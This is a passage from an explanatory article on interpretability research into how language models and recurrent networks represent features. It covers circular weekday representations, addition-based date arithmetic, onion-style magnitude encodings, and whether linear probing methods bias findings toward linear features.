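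| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| y | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

A linear probe can pick out any single day. For Monday, it can check whether x is above 0.8, and for any other day it can use that day's direction with the same threshold. But no linear probe in this plane can separate Monday and Thursday from the other five days. The line from Monday to Thursday crosses the line from Wednesday to Saturday at about (−0.22, 0.28). A weighted sum that is above the threshold for both Monday and Thursday is also above it at the crossing point, so it can't be below the threshold for both Wednesday and Saturday, because then it would have to be below at that point too.

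A linear probe restricted to the plane can separate only runs of consecutive days, which make up 44 of the 128 possible groups, counting no days and all seven. A probe that uses the full activations might still separate Monday and Thursday from the other days by using other differences between them.

Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A map position might be reducible, because latitude and longitude could be independent. The coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because knowing x leaves at most two possible values for y.

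The circle still fits the formula for the linear representation hypothesis if x and y are the feature strengths and each has its own direction. Engels and colleagues accept this and reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. However, adding vectors in the plane doesn't always combine their meanings. For example, the average of the Monday and Wednesday vectors points toward Tuesday and is 62% as long as the Tuesday vector.

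They also tested whether models use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activations to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over the prompts. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the circles too, but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't ensure that a model can calculate with it.

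### What the circle does

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds days and months using ordinary addition rather than by rotating around the circle. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from questions about months into unrelated addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time and never answered with a month.

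The result of the sum appears around layer 18, but a circle for the answer doesn't reliably appear at that position until layers 22 to 25. The addition uses other circles, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers regardless of the length of the week or year. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the starting day, because the weekday circle can represent that day without being used in the addition.

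Positions between the days of the week may have no meaning of their own, though Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day toward its neighbors, as if the circle also represented the time of day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted smooth curves through activations and found that distances along the curves matched distances between the outputs those activations produced.

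Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a smooth ring through Llama-3.1-8B's activations for the seven days of the week and moved the activations around it. When they did this at layer 28, near the output, the model's predictions changed smoothly, but at layer 2 the predictions changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the same distance along the model's early–late direction, which lies outside the weekday plane, changed it by one to two hours.

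Sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't produce activations between those days on the ring either. The activations moved toward the center but stayed on the line from the center to one of the days. The ring therefore seems to consist of seven separate states. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are themselves discrete, so continuous features such as color might behave differently.

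They also found that context and day combine approximately by addition, even though the days form a ring. In excerpts from the web, each day's activations varied widely, with a spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius. Most of this variation came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days by roughly the same vector. Subtracting that shift reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius.

### Positions stored as magnitudes

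Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a stronger counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. Small networks learned to store each symbol at a different scale depending on its position, much as a decimal such as 0.735 stores three digits. The first digit is easy to read, but one cannot tell whether the second digit is 3 by comparing the number with a single threshold. One has to identify the first digit and subtract it before reading the second.

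In the simplest version, the activations are

h = s₁e(i₁) + s₂e(i₂) + s₃e(i₃) + …

where e(i) is the vector for symbol i and the scales s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on get rapidly smaller. This is still a sum, but the same symbol in two positions adds the same direction twice, so the features have no separate directions to probe. Csordás and colleagues call these *onion representations*, because the network peels off one layer at a time.

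To test this, they tried to change stored symbols without disturbing the rest of the sequence. One method replaced the part of the activations lying in a separate linear subspace for each position, and another did the same for each pair of neighboring symbols. The onion method swapped one symbol's vector for another's at the scale for that position. The table shows how often the network then repeated the intended sequence:

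| Method | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single symbols | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, pairs of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The smallest networks solve the task almost perfectly, but the linear methods fail on them. Neither a linear probe nor an ordinary nonlinear probe could decode the whole sequence from a 64-unit network at once. Separate directions for each of the 30 symbols in every position would be hard to fit into 64 dimensions, whereas the onion representation needs only 30 directions, used at different scales.

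This refutes the claim that all networks represent everything linearly, but the example is a special case, because an onion suits a task that retrieves items in a fixed order and would be a poor way to store facts needed in any order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models might also use onions, since they too have many features to fit into few dimensions, but they did not test any such models.

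### Do linear tools select linear features?

Researchers use probes, projections and steering vectors to look for directions, so they may find linear features because they rarely look for anything else. Millidge raised this possibility in the 2023 post, and Csordás and colleagues warn that the field is settling on methods that can detect only linear solutions.

Linear tools can fail, as they did on the small recurrent networks. Park and colleagues also found no common direction for the relation between a thing and its parts. But researchers may respond to a failure by looking for a better description of the feature. Linear probes worked poorly on Othello-GPT until researchers relabeled the discs, and it is now one of the best-known examples of a linear representation. The new labels were a real discovery about the network, but if researchers can keep redefining a feature until it becomes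 linear, the number of linear features they report is weak evidence of how common such features are.

Interventions better address the objection that the method alone produced the effect. If it had, random directions should work as well as the ones found by probes, but in tests by Sadeghi and Becker they had a much smaller effect. This supports the particular directions tested, but the same layer could also contain nonlinear features.

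There are also theoretical reasons to expect linear features. One is that each neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also argues that training itself produces linear representations, using a mathematical model in which hidden yes-or-no concepts generate the text. These arguments don't rely on probe results, but their strength depends on how well the assumptions describe real language.

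Linear tools can also help researchers find features that aren't one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. This worked because each circle lies in a plane. The method would probably not have revealed an onion representation.

The onion method succeeded about 95% of the time on the largest recurrent networks, even though they store each position in its own linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues think the method is flexible enough to imitate the linear solution. A successful nonlinear intervention therefore doesn't show that a representation is nonlinear unless simpler linear interventions fail, as they did in the smallest networks.

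The selection objection is strongest against estimates of how much of a network is linear, such as Millidge's 90%. Such an estimate requires a sample of features chosen regardless of whether linear tools can find them, and no one yet knows how to list a network's features that way.
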